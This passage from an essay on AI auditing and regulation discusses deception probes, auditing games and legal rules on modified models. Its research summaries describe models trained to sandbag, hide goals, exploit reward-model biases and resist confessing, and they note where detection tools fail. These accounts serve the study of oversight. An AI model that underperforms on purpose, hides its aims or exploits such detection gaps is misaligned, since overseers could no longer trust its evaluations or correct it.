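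For deception, a procedure for producing examples may be what carries over from one network to another. Nyoma put models in a bluffing game and kept only the facts that a model knew and chose to lie about, which left 24 of 35 facts for one model and 11 for another. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted a model to adopt harmful and harmless personas and used the differences in its activations to choose which directions a probe could read. These probes generalized better across ten test sets than probes trained on raw activations. Researchers could give the same prompts to any new model.

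A rule to "run this probe" is much easier to verify than one that sets an error rate, since an inspector can compare the probe's numbers with those in the rule. To verify an error rate, the inspector needs enough labelled examples that the developer has not trained on. A probe that misses none of 300 deceptive examples could still have a true miss rate of about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The rule must also specify the kind of examples, because thresholds that Tsatsos set to catch 90 per cent of harmful prompts from one source caught only 19 to 34 per cent from another. It must limit false alarms too, since a detector could otherwise meet the required miss rate by flagging everything. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56 per cent of harmless coding sessions, which would mean 5,600 false alarms in a million such sessions.

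The strongest reason to prefer the second rule is that the first can fail without anyone noticing. An old probe still returns a number on a new network of the same width. If the direction has moved, the probe may fail to raise an alarm even though the developer fully complies with the rule. An error-rate rule can also fail if the test examples are unlike real cases or the labels are wrong, but an overseer can find and correct those faults without knowing how the next model works.

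The rule also lets developers change the kind of detector. If no probe on a new model reaches the required rate, they can add a language model that reads the text, as Kramár and colleagues did for uncertain prompts. If that also fails, developers at least know that nobody can yet monitor the new model for this property to the required standard.

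## Audits and legal rules: what a finding about one model says about the next

An audit examines one system for a few days or weeks, but people rely on its conclusions long afterwards, when the developer may have altered or replaced the model. Whether the conclusions still hold depends on what has changed and what the auditor found. Courts and regulators face a similar problem when deciding whether a rule about one model also covers an altered or copied version.

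### From identical weights to a new architecture

If two models have identical weights and run in the same way, every finding about one applies to the other, but it is hard to know that both conditions hold. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the name of an online model refers to a whole configuration, including weights, hidden instructions, filters, software and hardware. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model had the same name throughout.

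Ristea and Mavroudis tested how stable such names are by sending a fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 69,600 times in all, over two months in 2026. They recorded the "fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with each reply to identify the configuration behind it. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints. Even the most stable name, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37, and the most common of these accounted for only 18.8 per cent of replies. Many of the differences may reflect harmless changes, such as a change of server, but an outside auditor can't tell which ones do.

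A developer can provide firmer evidence by running the model on secure hardware that certifies which weights and settings produced each reply. Without the developer's help, an auditor has to compare new replies with old ones. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that auditors using such tests can mistake an honest change of settings for a substituted model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) advises auditors to rerun any audit that spans an update instead of reusing old reference answers.

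If the developer has only compressed the weights by rounding them, the auditor can expect most abilities to survive. A finding that the audited model lacks an ability is less reliable for the compressed one, since rounding brought back much of the news text that one Llama model had unlearned. The auditor can easily check whether the findings still hold by asking both models the same questions, starting with whatever the developer claimed to have removed.

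Findings about what a model can do tend to hold up better after fine-tuning than findings about what it refuses to do. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, on harmless examples. Its rate of complying with harmful requests rose by 53 percentage points on one benchmark, while its accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by only 5. *SafeTune* (2026) reports the same effect across families of open models. It also finds that safety results vary widely even within one family, so an auditor can't test one fine-tuned version and assume the others are similar.

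The auditor also has to use the same tests before and after fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety could change with the choice of benchmark or automated judge. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent replies, which the judges scored unreliably.

A distilled copy can behave like its teacher even when the tools that exposed the teacher's behaviour fail on the copy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes. Researchers use such models, called "model organisms", to test auditing tools because they know what the tools should find. Szablewski and colleagues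 adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then distilled them into students built on a different base model.

One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. With its help, an AI investigator identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the original models but only 16.3 per cent on the distilled students. Failure to find a quirk with this tool is therefore weaker evidence of its absence in a student than in the original model. An audit of the original can still suggest what to look for, but the auditor has to look for it in the student's behaviour.

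Whether a finding carries over to a retrained model depends largely on whether the developer trained it the same way. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models on the same data in two other orders, and the tools' scores hardly changed. However, all the runs started from the same base model, and the cake quirk was hard to detect in most of them. Changing the training method, or how the training data was generated, made a large difference to how easily the tools found a quirk, although the models still showed it about equally often.

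Part of the reason may be that some recipes damage a model more than others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional next-token predictions from a middle layer. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Retraining from new random weights is a larger change than any of these, and the predictions of models retrained this way differ most on rare tokens. The auditor can reuse the tests and expect common behaviour to recur, but has to test for rare behaviour again.

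When auditors move to a new architecture, they can keep the criterion and the test questions but have to validate the tools again. The training methods that best hid a quirk in one family of models did not always hide it best in another. The amount of access an auditor needs can also change. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, lie detectors that saw only the text of a reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral (0.5 is chance). A rule limiting auditors to the text would therefore harm an audit of Mistral much more than an audit of Gemma. Both models are transformers, so a larger change of design might matter more.

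There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers, and the criteria for what counts as a material change. AI auditors lack the established thresholds for materiality that financial auditors have.

### Kim's dilemma for auditors

Suppose an auditor tests a probe for deception on forty fine-tuned copies of one model, and it works on all of them. Kim would compare this to testing a claim about jade, which is two different minerals, on forty pieces of jadeite and no nephrite. Either deceptive models are alike enough inside for the result to extend to a new architecture, or "deceptive model" is too mixed a category to support general findings about probes.

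The experiments with planted quirks suggest that whether a finding about one model applies to the next depends on the finding, as Block argued about pain. The category "models with the cake quirk" is good for predicting what users will see, because the researchers selected the models for that behavior, but poor for predicting whether an activation oracle will reveal the quirk. Auditors can learn how far a tool's results extend by deliberately varying the realizers. A probe that works on eight models spanning four training methods and two architectures has passed a harder test than one that works on forty copies of the same model.

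### What access to weights and activations adds

Auditors often ask functional questions, such as whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game at Anthropic, the best-known attempt to measure how auditors' access to a model affects the answer. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that did not need it.

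*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, though it comes from only four teams and one model.

Auditors did worse in a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which were "sandbagging", or hiding an ability by underperforming on tests. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models from transcripts, prompts and probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. It misjudged most of the models in both phases.

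The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers did not reveal the sandbagging. Probes on the activations did better, but they also raised false alarms about harmless quirks that the red team had planted, such as a habit of using double negatives. The most useful access in this game was permission to change the weights through training and see how the model responded. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

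Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught the models each behaviour through either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

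| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. These three tools require more access than an ordinary chat window gives, but they don't read activations. The usual division between "black-box" and "white-box" access therefore leaves out a middle level that can be very useful to an auditor.

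The value of internal access depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points for models given the stronger training. Some of this may reflect the agent's limits, as it often failed to follow up evidence from its tools. A newer method, *WaXup* (2026), aims to put the hidden behaviour into words. In tests on 56 smaller models, it did better than its baseline with all four combinations of training.

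One of the successes shows how internal evidence can help answer a functional question. A model was biased against the regulation of AI, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. When it could also see the features from a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. The features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which told the agent what to ask about, and the model's answers then revealed the bias. (Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and choosing how replies began led to 15.)

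Some functional questions need internal access more than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* compares three:

- How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups of people? The outputs define this gap, so seeing the hidden layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries could reduce it by 0.04 to 0.10.
- Did the developer secretly answer a query with the model's response to a different one? Detectors that saw only the prediction did no better than chance, and they improved as they saw more of the model.
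- Is a language model lying? With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, detectors scored 0.92. Without any hidden layers, they scored 0.90 even with 3,000 transcripts.

We would expect this if deception depends partly on what happens inside a model. But the lie detectors learned much that was specific to their training examples. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds.

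*Pando* (2026) adds that the auditor's need for access depends on the model's honesty. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. When the explanation was missing or false, which worries auditors most, some of those tools helped. In all these studies, researchers had planted the behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the benefits may not carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

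### Copyright: can weights contain a copy?

The choice of level can decide a copyright case. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled largely for GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, in a case against OpenAI. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics of nine popular songs in their parameters. OpenAI replied that the models contained only statistical patterns, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich*.

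The Munich Regional Court held that a model reproduces lyrics in the legal sense both when it memorizes them and when it outputs them (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of training data, but the court did not extend it to the training itself.

The court relied on evidence from the models' outputs to apply a criterion about their weights. GEMA pointed out that simple prompts produced large parts of the lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form and ordered OpenAI not to store them on infrastructure in Germany.

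A week earlier, the English High Court had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on its photographs, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It later obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

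The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts asked whether the weights contained a copy, but the Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics, while the English court proceeded on the basis that the model stored no photographs. Both disputes continued after these rulings. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court, and the appeal was still open when the lower court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, on 31 July 2026. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this case concerned the music generator Suno and six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", and that the judgment was not yet final. Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reports that a central question was again whether the system stores the songs.

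The Munich approach affects what counts as a remedy. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might use filters, buy licences or retrain their models. A filter stops the lyrics from reaching users but leaves them in the weights, so it would deal with only one of the two reproductions the court identified. A developer who removed the lyrics through small edits to the weights would have to check that rounding the weights did not restore them. The finding about GPT-4o doesn't settle whether a successor contains the lyrics, but anyone can test the successor with the same prompts, whatever its architecture.

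### Privacy rules, deletion orders and modified models

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of EU countries, set a more functional standard in *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Models with different weights could meet this standard, and a compressed or fine-tuned version could fail it even if the original passed. The result could also change for the same model if a company publishes the weights, because outsiders would gain ways of extracting data that its paying customers never had.

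The Opinion treats a model's history as a separate matter. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made it truly anonymous before deploying it, the unlawful training should not make the later use unlawful. The definition of exact unlearning, by contrast, depends entirely on how the model was made.

Orders to delete models also depend on how the models were made. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its customers' photographs. A similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed in 2023. The regulator needed to know only which data the company had used, and did not have to show that the photographs could still be recovered from the weights. A company's records are better evidence of which data it used than any test of its models.

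The European Union uses computing power to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold for the modification at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original developer trains the model further, it normally still counts as the same model.

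This rule would be a bad guide to whether an audit is still valid, though it is easy to apply and may be a sensible way to assign paperwork. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a model that had been kept from learning medicine could gain the ability to predict medical text after training on about 0.01 per cent as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. The threshold is over 3,000 times higher. Ristea and Mavroudis note that California instead requires developers to disclose any "substantial modification". This wording leaves more room for judgement about what the change does.

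### Capability thresholds, weight security and distillation

Developers' safety frameworks use functional triggers, based on what a model can do, but much of the protection they require applies to the file containing its weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2.0, 2025) defines "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a weapon of mass destruction. A model that reaches one of these levels needs stronger protection against theft of its weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) followed the same pattern.

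Anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. But a competitor can also copy abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's replies. Distillation transfers no weights, so a comparison of the two models' weight files would find nothing in common.

The US and Chinese governments are now in dispute over distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers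 said it was one factor among several. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

The rules in this section would treat a distilled student very differently:

| Rule | What it applies to | Does it cover a distilled student? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich ruling on lyrics | Copies of works in the weights | Yes, if the student can reproduce the lyrics |
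| *Opinion 28/2024* | Personal data that people could extract | Only after a separate assessment of the student |
| Deletion orders | Models developed with particular data | Arguably, since the data shaped the teacher's replies |
| EU rule on modified models | Computing power used for the modification | No, if the student started from random weights, as it is then a new model |
| Capability thresholds | What a model can do | Only if the student's developer has adopted them |
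| Weight security | The file of weights | No |

It is difficult to prove that one model was distilled from another for a related reason. Two models can give similar answers because one learned from the other or because both learned from the same public text, and the convergence between separately trained models makes the second explanation more plausible. Records of who sent millions of queries, and what they asked, would be better evidence than a comparison of the finished models. An auditor could also use those records to see which of the teacher's abilities the queries covered, and so where to begin auditing the student.
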